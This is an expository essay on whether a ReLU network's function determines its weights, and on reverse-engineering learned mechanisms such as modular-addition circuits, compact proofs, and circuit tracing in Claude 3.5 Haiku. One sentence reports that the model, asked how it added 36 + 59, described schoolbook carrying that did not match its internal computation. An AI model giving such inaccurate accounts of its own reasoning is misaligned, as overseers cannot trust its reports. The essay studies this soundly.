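Two kinds of change to the weights never affect a ReLU network's output. One is to reorder the units in a hidden layer, moving each unit's incoming and outgoing weights along with it. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 possible orders. The other is to rescale a unit. Writing $\sigma$ for the ReLU, we have

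$$\sigma(cz) = c\,\sigma(z) \qquad \text{for every } c > 0,$$

so we can multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by $c$ and divide its outgoing weights by $c$.

Neither change meaningfully affects the mechanism. In the hand-sized network, $h_1$ carries the positive part of $x$. If we double its incoming weight and halve its outgoing ones, it carries twice that amount, and the smaller outgoing weights cancel the doubling. At most, a description of the network needs a new label or a new unit. Researchers therefore count all these versions as one when they ask whether a function determines the weights.

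### Two networks for the absolute value

Both of these networks have one input and two hidden units, and both compute $|x|$ on the interval from −3 to 3:

$$A(x) = \sigma(x) + \sigma(-x), \qquad B(x) = 2\sigma(x) - \sigma(x+3) + 3.$$

| Input $x$ | $\sigma(x)$, in both | $\sigma(-x)$, in $A$ | $\sigma(x+3)$, in $B$ | Output of $A$ | Output of $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
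| −2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| −5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 3 |

Network $A$ splits the input into a positive and a negative part and adds them. In $B$, the unit $\sigma(x+3)$ is on throughout the interval, so it outputs $x + 3$. Subtracting it and adding 3 gives the line $-x$, and adding $2\sigma(x)$ turns that line upwards at zero. We can't get from $A$ to $B$ by reordering and rescaling, because rescaling doesn't move the point where a unit switches, which is 0 for $\sigma(-x)$ and −3 for $\sigma(x+3)$.

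On the interval, an exact tree for either network would have the same two leaves, $-x$ and $x$. But the networks respond differently when we intervene on a hidden unit. If we hold the second unit at zero while each network processes $x = 2$, the output of $A$ stays at 2 and the output of $B$ rises to 7.

The networks differ below −3, where $B$ stays at 3. No data set confined to the interval could reveal this difference. For every $t \ge 3$, $2\sigma(x) - \sigma(x+t) + t$ also agrees with $|x|$ on the interval. On the whole line, however, $A$ is the only solution with two hidden units, apart from reordering and rescaling. The graph of $|x|$ bends only at zero. If one unit switched anywhere else, the other would have to both cancel that bend and create the one at zero, which a single unit cannot do.

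The same thing happens with many inputs when the data never vary in some direction. The first-layer weights can then change by any amount in that direction, and *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) lists this among the changes that preserve a network's function on its data. For example, if one pixel is black in every picture, the weights on that pixel can have any value, and they affect the output only when the network is given a picture in which the pixel isn't black.

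### Recovering weights from outputs

Over a large enough domain, a function can reveal a lot about the weights behind it, because its graph folds where a unit switches and changes the slope. Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, consider architectures with one output, at least two units in every hidden layer, and layers that never widen from input to output. For each such architecture, they construct a network whose function determines its weights, up to reordering and rescaling, among all "general" networks of that architecture. Almost all networks are general, since the condition only excludes coincidences such as two units that cancel exactly. The theorem does not cover the networks $A$ and $B$, because their hidden layer is wider than their single input.

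This is itself an existence proof, so it does not say whether a trained network has the same property.

Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, start from an unknown network instead, and recover its weights by choosing inputs and observing outputs:

1. Query the network along many random lines and locate the points where the slope changes.
2. Fit a flat boundary near each point and check whether it continues straight far away. If it does, it belongs to a first-layer unit, and its equation gives the unit's weights and bias up to scale and sign.
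3. Follow each remaining boundary until it crosses boundaries that are already known. How sharply it bends there gives the weight between the two units.

The bent boundary of $k_1$ in the hand-sized network shows how the last step works. At the bend, the coefficients of $x$ and $y$ in the sum entering $k_1$ change from $(0, 1)$ to $(-1, 1)$. The difference, $(-1, 0)$, is −1 times the weights of $h_1$, $(1, 0)$, so the weight from $h_1$ to $k_1$ is −1.

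Rolnick and Körding prove that, apart from vanishingly rare exceptions, the method recovers the architecture and the hidden layers' weights if neighbouring regions have different formulas and the boundaries of any two connected units cross. The hand-sized network fails the first condition. Below $y = 0$ it outputs $-y$ on both sides of the line $x = 0$, so half of $h_1$'s boundary can't be detected from the output. As we saw at the start, another network with different weights gives the same outputs.

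In experiments on networks trained to recognise digits or to memorise random labels, the method recovered first-layer weights very accurately, and the number of queries grew in proportion to the number of units in that layer. In two-layer networks, it also recovered most of the second layer, but sometimes missed a small fraction of the weights. Some of these gaps are unavoidable, because if two connected units are never on at the same time, the weight between them can change slightly without affecting the output.

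Units that are always on cause a different problem, because an observer never sees them switch. For example, the unit $\sigma(x+3)$ is always on for inputs between −3 and 3. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) reports such units in networks trained on pictures of digits and clothing. The number of random queries needed to make some of them switch would grow exponentially with depth. The paper also offers a recovery algorithm that handles these units.

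### How much freedom remains

In *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) estimated how often networks with random weights can be changed without altering their function, other than by reordering and rescaling units. For each network, they counted the independent ways small weight changes can alter its function. If the count reaches its theoretical maximum, the network probably allows no other function-preserving changes. With three hidden layers, 25, 48 and 66 percent of random networks reached the maximum at widths of 5, 10 and 15 units. With five hidden layers, only 1, 3 and 5 percent did. They measured networks before training and left the effect of training to future work.

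The latest theorem in this line is more favourable to the possibility of unique weights. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) proves that every architecture with at least two inputs and two units per hidden layer has some setting of its weights that is completely determined by the function it computes, up to the harmless changes, and that the same holds for all settings close enough to it. But the paper also constructs networks that have no surplus units and whose weights can still vary continuously without changing the function. Removing surplus units therefore does not guarantee a unique set of weights.

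Grillo and Montúfar also narrow the reading of Rolnick and Körding's theorem. It establishes uniqueness among networks that meet its conditions, and a network that violates them might still compute the same function. Moreover, the folds alone do not show which side of a boundary a unit in the last hidden layer is on. Sometimes the function does not show it either. For all $x$ and $y$,

$$\sigma(x) + \sigma(y) + \sigma(-x-y) = \sigma(-x) + \sigma(-y) + \sigma(x+y),$$

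because $\sigma(z) - \sigma(-z) = z$ and the three differences add up to zero. At $(1, 2)$, the left side is $1 + 2 + 0$ and the right side is $0 + 0 + 3$. The two networks have the same boundaries, but wherever a unit is on in one, its counterpart is off in the other. This is a coincidence of the kind that Phuong and Lampert exclude, and a small change to one of the weights would usually break it.

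Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, describe all the freedom at once. They translate networks into formulas of a logic in which truth values range from 0 to 1. Leaving aside some degenerate cases, two networks compute the same function for inputs between 0 and 1 exactly when the axioms of this logic turn one formula into the other. One of the axioms expresses the fact that

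$$\sigma(x - y) + y = \sigma(y - x) + x.$$

Both sides equal the larger of $x$ and $y$. The left side starts with $y$ and adds any amount by which $x$ exceeds it, while the right side starts with $x$ and adds any amount by which $y$ exceeds it. These procedures differ, but a single step of algebra connects them. Networks with different numbers of layers can also compute the same function. For example, $\sigma(x) - \sigma(x-1)$, with one hidden layer, and $\sigma(1 - \sigma(1-x))$, with two, both limit $x$ to the range from 0 to 1.

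### Trained networks with the same task

Training might always produce the same mechanism even though others exist. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, using strings of balanced brackets, such as [()], with limited nesting depth (a bounded Dyck language). To predict a closing bracket, a network needs the type of the last unmatched open bracket. A programmer would keep the open brackets on a stack and remove each one when its partner arrives. Earlier researchers had found attention patterns that resemble this, with most of the attention on the last unmatched open bracket.

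Wen's group studied two-layer transformers whose first layer passes on only each bracket's type and depth. They prove, under mild assumptions, that such a network predicts optimally at every length only if each matched pair cancels out in the second layer. After the symbols [(), for instance, the contributions of ( and ) must offset each other, which leaves only the contribution of [. Many attention patterns allow this, even uniform attention, which gives every earlier position equal weight. Networks restricted to uniform attention reached more than 99 percent accuracy, although their attention pattern contains no information about the brackets.

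Ordinary training did not produce one pattern either. Wen and colleagues trained transformers from 40 random starts, and all the networks predicted at least 97 percent of closing brackets correctly. Yet the average squared difference between their attention patterns on one string was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. Restricting the architecture enough can remove most of this variation. When the researchers fixed the output of the first layer to a simple code for bracket type and depth, the difference fell to 0.24.

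Wen and colleagues also prove that two transformers that compute quite different functions can contain the same weight matrix. The word "uninterpretable" in their title refers to methods that examine one attention pattern or one matrix at a time. They see no conflict between their result and research that traces how the parts of a particular network work together.

### The same picture from different internals

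The bracket networks made slightly different predictions, so their functions were similar but not equal. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks whose outputs match almost perfectly over the entire domain. Each network draws a single picture by taking a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre as inputs and outputting its colour. Since the inputs cover a flat square, the activity of every hidden unit can also be displayed as a picture.

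One network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked from random variations. After many generations, one line of descent produced a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted its network into ordinary layers. They then used gradient descent to train a second network, with the same architecture but random starting weights, to reproduce the skull, and the two pictures look identical.

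In the bred network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the hidden units show an irregular patchwork, and the two halves match only at the output. Kumar and colleagues call this organisation fractured, because the network computes the two sides separately, and entangled, because a change intended for one feature disturbs others. Varying a single weight in the bred network could open the mouth or close one eye, while similar changes in the trained network distorted the whole picture.

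Kumar and colleagues also looked at combinations of units and varied the weights in random directions, because the trained network might contain the same tidy features spread across many units, where looking at individual units would miss them. The bred skull still changed in meaningful ways, while the trained one still broke up. Networks with only ReLU units gave similar results.

The comparison covers three pictures, and breeding differs from gradient descent in several ways. People chose the variations, the architecture grew along with the picture, and there was no fixed target at the start, so we can't tell which difference produced the tidier internals. Extending the finding from pictures of skulls to language models is also speculative. In the main behavioural example, GPT-3 added pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three trials but got the same sum wrong each time with chickens,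 ducks and geese. This suggests that its arithmetic depended on the objects, but doesn't show the internal cause.

### Several accounts of one network

Even when the weights are known and fixed, several simplified accounts of a network's mechanism can pass the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three units each and computes whether exactly one of two yes-or-no inputs is yes.

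They first looked for circuits that got every answer right on their own, and found 85 in this one network. They then tried to label each unit in a circuit with a logical operation. Suppose a unit outputs $a + b$, which is 0, 1 or 2. If we count 1 and 2 as "yes", the unit computes "$a$ or $b$", and if we count only 2, it computes "$a$ and $b$". They accepted a labelling if the labels in each layer followed from those in the layer before, and each circuit had about 536 such labellings on average.

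A second strategy starts with a proposed algorithm and searches for units that behave like its intermediate results. The test copies the state of those units from a run on one input into a run on another and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Craver's account of mechanisms calls for this kind of test. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms and found 159 places in the network where one or the other passed the test perfectly.

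In a larger set of experiments, as the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of passing accounts rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. Training a network on more logical operations at once reduced these numbers, but only up to about four operations. A network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

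These counts exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. Two circuits count separately even if they differ by one superfluous connection, and all 85 circuits can be sufficient at once. But with so many sufficient circuits, reproducing the outputs is not enough to show that any one of them is *the* mechanism. The tasks are also tiny. They have only four combinations of inputs, apart from some added noise, so each unit takes few distinct values and many labels fit. Richer tasks might eliminate most of the alternatives, though Méloux and colleagues reasonably ask anyone who expects this to demonstrate it.

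### Convergence and usefulness

The first of two good replies to this evidence is that training may reach only a small part of the range of weights that compute the same function. Simon and colleagues count representations shared across models among the universal phenomena that point towards a theory of deep learning. Grigsby and colleagues cite experiments in which separately trained networks had very different weights, but were close once researchers put their units in a matching order. The error could stay low along a straight path between the reordered networks. The layer that von Oswald's group trained on regression passed a similar test against a constructed one.

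This is evidence against the idea that every training run produces a different mechanism. But low error along the path does not prove that two networks use the same intermediate quantities, and some small networks learn different algorithms for modular addition. Where networks do converge on the same mechanism, the cause must be the data, the architecture and the training method together. The function alone could not have produced the agreement, so an expressivity proof cannot explain it.

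The other reply is that we may not need a unique account. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic view on which an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict or control the network. They compare this to classical mechanics, where nobody has to choose between the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations because they make the same predictions in different terms. The comparison holds for two accounts of a network only if they make the same predictions about everything their users intend to do with it, including changing its parts.

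### When the choice matters

If we know that two networks agree on every input they will receive, we don't need to know their mechanisms to predict their outputs. The two skull networks draw the same picture, and someone who only wants the picture can use either. The mechanism matters when the tests cover only some of the inputs, as with $A$ and $B$ below −3. The bracket networks learned from strings of fewer than 28 symbols, and many did much worse on strings of 400 to 500. Among the networks with a simplified first layer, those whose matched pairs cancelled more completely tended to do better on the long strings, so knowing the mechanism helped predict differences that accuracy on short strings could not. When Wen and colleagues added a penalty that encouraged cancellation during training, accuracy on long strings improved.

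How to edit a network depends on its mechanism, even if another network computes the same function on every input. An engineer can change the skull's mouth by adjusting one weight in the bred network, but Kumar and colleagues found no weight in the trained network that gave such control. An engineer who relies on an account that correctly describes one network's outputs may therefore edit the wrong part of another.

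Whether an auditor needs to look inside a network depends on what the auditor has to certify. Suppose that inputs $a$ and $b$ are equal in all of a bank's records, and that the law forbids using $b$. A network that computes $\sigma(a)$ and one that computes $\sigma(b)$ give the same score to every past applicant, but only the first is lawful. The auditor can tell them apart by testing both on invented applicants for whom $a$ and $b$ differ. This test doesn't detect a network that computes $b$ in its hidden layers and then cancels it before the output. That network's scores are lawful, but $b$ could affect the output if the bank later retrains the last layer or reuses the earlier ones for another product. An auditor who has to rule out that risk needs to know what the hidden units compute.

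## Reverse-engineering studies of learned weights

Researchers studying what a network's hidden units compute often start with a task simple enough that they can check every part of their explanation. Much of this work uses modular addition, where the answer $(a+b) \bmod n$ is the remainder after dividing $a+b$ by the modulus $n$. On a clock, for example, $n = 12$, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock.

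Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. The network has four attention heads followed by a layer of 512 ReLU units. It receives each number from 0 to 112 as a separate symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 5 comes after 4. Training used 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon answered all of those correctly but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the rest rose to almost 100 percent, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

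A lookup table filled in from the training pairs could not have answered the rest, so the network must have found something more general.

### Adding by rotation

Nanda's team found that the network places the numbers around a circle and adds them by rotation. Let $w = 2\pi k/n$, where the whole number $k$ is a frequency that sets how far apart neighbouring numbers sit on the circle. The algorithm has four steps:

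1. Turn each input into a point on the circle, $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$ and $(\cos wb, \sin wb)$.
2. Find the point for the sum, using $\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$ and $\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb$.
3. Give every possible answer $c$ the score $\cos w(a+b-c) = \cos w(a+b)\cos wc + \sin w(a+b)\sin wc$. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the correct answer.
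4. Repeat this for several frequencies, add up the scores, and choose the answer with the highest total.

Take $n = 7$, $a = 5$ and $b = 4$, so the correct answer is 2. The scores are:

| Candidate answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With one frequency, the correct answer scores 0.38 higher than the best wrong answer. With two, the lead grows to 1.60, because the wrong answers that score well at one frequency score badly at the other. For $n = 113$, a single frequency would give a lead of only about 0.0015. The trained network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

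### Testing the account against the weights

The first evidence came from the weights from the hidden units to the outputs. They consist almost exactly of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, and the remainder is less than 0.55 percent of the whole by size. When Nanda and colleagues combined the hidden units' activity according to each pattern, they got ten quantities that were approximately the cosines and sines of $w(a+b)$ from step 2. These formulas explained between 93 and 98 percent of the variation in the quantities.

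They then interfered with the network. The loss in the table is higher when the network gives the correct answer less probability. Giving all 113 answers equal probability would produce a loss of 4.73.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Replace the activity of 433 hidden units by trigonometric formulas | $2.5 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Keep only the ten patterns in the hidden layer | $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ |
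| Remove the ten patterns from the hidden layer | 5.27 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the outputs | $0.72 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Replace the outputs by a weighted sum of the five cosine scores | $0.47 \times 10^{-7}$ |

Removing what the account treats as essential destroys the network's performance, while performance improves slightly when what it treats as irrelevant is removed. Craver's view of mechanisms requires this kind of test, and no expressivity proof could pass it. The account is still incomplete, because the other 79 hidden units did not fit the formulas well enough to be replaced, and the formulas describe the ReLU layer's output but not how the layer produces it.

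Knowing the mechanism also helped explain grokking. Throughout training, Nanda's team measured the loss after removing everything except the five frequencies from the outputs. This loss began to fall thousands of passes before accuracy on new pairs improved. The network was building the rotation algorithm while its outputs still depended largely on memorised answers. Weight decay, a rule that steadily shrinks all the weights, then removed the memorised part.

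### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that a small change to the transformer can lead to a different algorithm. They added modulo 59. In a transformer with ordinary, learned attention they found the rotation algorithm, which they named the clock. They then fixed the attention so that both inputs always counted equally. The network could now only average the two points before the ReLU layer, which gives their midpoint:

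$$\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\; \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big).$$

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle. On a twelve-hour dial, for example, 0 + 1 and 4 + 9 both give 1. The midpoints of these two pairs lie on the same line, on opposite sides of the centre. The lines for different sums divide the disc like a pizza, and the network finds the answer by working out which slice the midpoint is in. The score for an answer $c$ becomes

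$$\Big|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big| \cos w(a+b-c).$$

The extra factor makes the pizza algorithm unreliable for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On the dial, the centre is the midpoint of both 1 and 7 and 2 and 8, so the midpoint can't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. The network compensates by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. It got 32.8 percent of the pairs right with only one circle left in place, and 91.4 percent with three. It got every pair right when each of the three also kept a fainter partner circle, on which numbers opposite on the main circle lie close together.

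For a single circle, the pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variation in this network's outputs, and the clock formula explained about 75 percent. Zhong and colleagues also trained transformers with attention between the two extremes. As they gave the learned attention more influence, the networks changed fairly sharply from pizzas to clocks. Many networks fitted neither description, and only about a third of the one-layer transformers that learned the task arranged the numbers in circles.

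### One algorithm or several

Researchers have since argued that these networks have more in common than Zhong's group thought. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) compare the networks to the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how several remainders can identify a number. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Similarly, a hidden unit switches on when the answer lies in one part of its circle. Each frequency arranges the numbers in a different order, so several frequencies together leave a single candidate.

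They prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. If we choose frequencies at random and want a 95 percent chance that the correct answer leads by at least a tenth of the maximum score, their formula gives six frequencies for a modulus of 113 and fourteen for a modulus of a million. The number of frequencies in trained networks also grew roughly logarithmically with the modulus.

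Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the clock does not arise naturally in practice. They grouped hidden units by frequency and examined each group as a whole. In a clock network that Zhong's team had published, the sums entering these grouped units formed the same disc as in a pizza network. Across hundreds of trained networks, those with learned attention were almost indistinguishable from those with fixed attention by this measure.

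This is good evidence that the two kinds of network represent the inputs similarly at that stage. It doesn't show that every later step is the same, and Zhong's group had found clear differences in how the outputs respond to each input. McCracken and colleagues describe a shared template that networks carry out in different ways, just as two programs can search a graph by the same method but store their data differently. The template is enough to predict how many frequencies a network will use, but not to edit the network.

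### A ReLU layer as numerical integration

Zhong's team had run the pizza networks' ReLU layer on every input to establish what it computes, which amounts to explaining it with a list of cases. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) gives a much shorter explanation, based on how the weights of each hidden unit relate to one another.

Almost every unit has one main frequency, the same for its incoming and outgoing weights. Leaving aside a factor that all units of that frequency share, unit $i$ computes $\max(0, \cos(s + \phi_i))$, where $s = w(a+b)/2$ and the angle $\phi_i$ comes from the unit's incoming weights. Its outgoing weight to answer $c$ is proportional to $\cos(wc + 2\phi_i)$, which has twice the incoming angle. The angles $\phi_i$ are spread fairly evenly around the circle across units.

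The output adds up the contributions of all these units. If $g_i$ is the strength of unit $i$, then

$$\sum_i g_i \max(0, \cos(s+\phi_i)) \cos(wc + 2\phi_i) \;\approx\; \int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \max(0, \cos(s+\phi)) \cos(wc+2\phi)\, d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos w(a+b-c).$$

The left side estimates the area under a curve with rectangles. Each unit supplies one rectangle, whose width is given by $g_i$ and whose height is the curve's value at $\phi_i$. The right side is the score the network must compute. When $a$, $b$ and $c$ are all zero, the exact area is 0.667. Twelve rectangles of equal width, with one centred at $\phi = 0$, give 0.715, and 24 give 0.678. The trained network has more than a hundred units for a typical frequency.

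This account also explains why the layer works for pairs that were not in the training data. The area formula holds for every $a$ and $b$, and the layer uses the same rectangles to estimate the area each time.

Yip and colleagues compared the network's sums with the exact integrals and found average errors of 3 to 5 percent for the main frequencies. They also proved limits on the error from the weights alone. The slope of the curve is never more than 2, which limits how far the curve can depart from a rectangle of a given width. Computing the limits this way takes time proportional to $59 + 512 = 571$, compared with $59^2 \times 512$, or about 1.8 million, for checking every pair of inputs. The proven limits are between 48 and 70 percent, much larger than the true errors, because the proof covers the case in which the errors of all the rectangles add up, whereas in the network they partly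 cancel.

The integral also accounts for an observation that neither earlier description fitted. The clock formula explained 98 percent of the variation in this network's complete outputs and the pizza formula only 86 percent, even though attention was fixed. Yip's team traced this to a weaker second frequency in each unit, usually twice the main one. It contributes

$$-\tfrac{\pi}{2}\cos w(a-b)\,\cos w(a+b-c),$$

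up to a scaling factor. When $a$ and $b$ are on opposite sides of the circle, $\cos w(a-b)$ is −1, so this term supports the correct answer most strongly where the pizza's own score vanishes.

The explanation does not fit every network. Yip's group trained 151 transformers with different random starts, and the main incoming and outgoing frequencies matched for all relevant units in 100 of them. Those 100 networks had 358 main frequencies in total, and the integral was accurate to within 10 percent for 82 percent of these frequencies.

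### What a list of regions would leave out

One could rewrite the same ReLU layer exactly as a list of linear models, one for each activation pattern. Only 3,481 pairs of numbers can enter the network, so the list could have at most 3,481 entries, and at that length each pair would have its own. Every entry would be correct, but the list would not show that they all come from estimating the area under one curve.

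An experiment by He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, suggests that the regions are not even essential to the mechanism. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 512 ReLU units to add modulo 23. Without changing any weights, they then replaced the ReLU by other functions:

| Function in the hidden units | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| $\max(0, z)$, as in training | 100% |
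| $\lvert z \rvert$ | 100% |
| $z^2$ | 100% |
| $z^4$ | 100% |
| $z$ | 4.1% |
| $z^3$ | 3.6% |

With $z^2$ instead of the ReLU in its hidden units, the network has no linear regions but still gives the right answers. The ReLU is the sum of a linear part and an absolute value, $\max(0, z) = \tfrac12(z + |z|)$. The linear parts cancel because the units' angles are spread around the circle, so only the absolute value matters, and it is an even function like $z^2$. The functions $z$ and $z^3$ are odd, and with them the network does no better than guessing.

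For the version with $z^2$ and perfectly spread angles, He and colleagues also derive the complete output. Apart from a constant, it has a peak at the correct answer and two peaks half as high at $2a$ and $2b$. For 3 + 5, the highest peak is at 8 and the two lower ones are at 6 and 10. They describe this as a majority vote, in which each unit gives a noisy score and the noise largely cancels.

### Measuring an explanation by the proof it permits

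Yip's limits on the error apply a general method for grading explanations. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method on a different task, in which a small transformer receives four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and must output the largest. The transformer has one attention head and no ReLU layer. The trained head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and then copies what it attends to. For the input 12, 40, 39, 7, about 77 percent of the attention goes to 40 and nearly all the rest to 39, so the model outputs 40.

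To test this account, Gross's team wrote programs that take a network's weights $\theta$ and return a number $C(\theta)$. They proved that

$$\forall \theta: \quad C(\theta) \le \text{accuracy of the network with weights } \theta.$$

Like an expressivity proof, this is a theorem about an architecture. Running the program on the learned weights $\theta^*$ turns the theorem into a statement about one trained network. One valid program tries all 16.8 million inputs and gives the exact accuracy, but it uses no understanding of the network. A better explanation should allow a shorter calculation, a higher guaranteed accuracy, or both.

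| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% | $2^{30}$ |
| Treat attention and copying as separate parts | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% | $2^{14}$ |
| Also use the rule that attention rises with the number | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% | $2^{13}$ |

The last column estimates how many free numbers would still be needed to describe the network if the explanation were correct. The second proof needs about four million times fewer operations than the first. It relies on attention producing a weighted average. If the network is right on a set of simple inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on inputs that mix them.

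The shortest proof guarantees a lower accuracy because its simplified description leaves out small parts of the weights, and the proof must assume that those parts do as much harm as possible. When Gross and colleagues applied the same type of short proof to different networks, the guarantee tended to be better for networks whose attention followed the simple rule more closely. So the method measures both how short an explanation is and how well it fits.

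Turning explanations into proofs can also help decide between rival accounts. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that learn to combine two reorderings of five objects into one. Two earlier teams had reported different algorithms for such networks. Wu and colleagues found structure that both had missed, and turned their own explanation and the two earlier ones into proofs. The proof based on their own explanation guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks and ran three times as fast as trying every input. They could not obtain a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation alone. For the remaining networks, a weak guarantee might mean that the explanation is wrong or only that the proof underestimates the network's accuracy.

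*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to judge any explanation of a network's mechanism, however researchers arrived at it. The judgment applies only to the property proved, which in these studies is accuracy.

### Why training finds the waves

Reverse-engineering shows which mechanism a network has, but not why training produced it. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) look for the reason in the training data. They use the data to derive the first stage of learning in a network with one hidden layer and small initial weights.

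For each fixed $a$, listing the correct answer for every $b$ gives the same sequence, shifted by $a$ places. The main part of the gradient depends on the data only through these shifts. Shifting a wave gives the same wave with a different starting point, and waves are the only patterns that every shift preserves in this way. The training equations therefore separate into one small system for each frequency. In every hidden unit, the frequencies grow independently at first, and the one with the best combination of initial size and alignment outgrows the others. He et al. reached a similar conclusion, but began their analysis with the waves.

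Weight decay shrinks to zero any frequency that grows too slowly. Wang and colleagues tested this on data in which a tenth of the training labels were random. Without weight decay, the network memorised all the labels and failed on new pairs. With a moderate amount, it added correctly and did not memorise the random labels. With too much, it learned nothing. The analysis goes beyond an expressivity proof by connecting the learned mechanism to the data and the training method. However, the derivation holds only while the weights are small, and the neat separation into waves depends on the regularity of the task.

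### Constructions as hypotheses and test cases

Constructions have been useful in this research as guesses about what to look for. In 2023, Andrey Gromov wrote down weights that let a network with one hidden layer of $z^2$ units add using waves. Yip's team point out that finding single-frequency weights in trained networks was not enough to show that the networks followed Gromov's formula. But later researchers knew from the formula which frequencies and angles to measure. The gradient-descent construction for in-context learning guided the experiments on linear regression in the same way.

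Researchers can also use hand-written weights to test interpretability methods. Lindner and colleagues (2023) built *Tracr*, a compiler that translates short programs, such as one that sorts a list, into the weights of a transformer. Because researchers know the program, they can check whether a method recovers it. A method that fails is unlikely to work on trained networks. Passing is weaker evidence that a method will work on them, because learned weights often don't keep each variable separate, as compiled weights do.

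Other researchers try to recover a program from learned weights. Gross's group cite work by Eric Michaud and others that does this automatically for very small recurrent networks. For larger networks, people still do much of the work by hand and usually recover a description rather than a runnable program. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) examines a network that receives numbers as pictures and generates a picture of their sum. Its hidden layers again contain waves that combine through the trigonometric identities, so the mechanism is not limited to networks that receive numbers as symbols.

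Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, made recovery easier by forcing most of a transformer's weights to be zero during training, so that each unit had only a few connections. In one example, the network had to close a piece of text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The researchers could follow the few units that detected the opening mark, recorded whether it was single or double, and carried this information to the end. As with the image classifiers that Chu's team constrained, the clearer account describes a network trained to be interpretable. The constraint also made the networks less capable for their size.

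### Large language models

Nobody can write down in advance the function a large language model should compute, as they can for addition, or test the model on every input. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, one prompt at a time. They replaced its ReLU-like layers with a larger set of units that are easier to interpret, and traced which of these units influenced the answer.

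When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated units for Texas and then used them to reach Austin. When the researchers replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. For 36 + 59, one set of units estimated the sum while another computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. But when the model was asked how it had found the answer, it gave the method taught in school, carrying the 1.

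These accounts pass the same kind of test as the modular addition studies, but they cover much less. Lindsey's team reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captured only part of the mechanism. The method also took the model's attention patterns as given instead of explaining them. In a companion study of a smaller model, replacing the original layers with the substitute units left the most likely next word unchanged only about half of the time. The researchers made up the difference with correction terms that have no interpretation.

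The small effects that an explanation leaves out can add up. Suppose it ignores a hundred effects, each of which may change a result by up to 0.01 in either direction. If they are independent, their total will typically be about 0.1, but without information about how they combine, a proof has to allow for a total of 1. Gross's team ran into this problem when they simplified several matrices separately in their one-layer transformer. The guaranteed limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the proof useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't accumulate.

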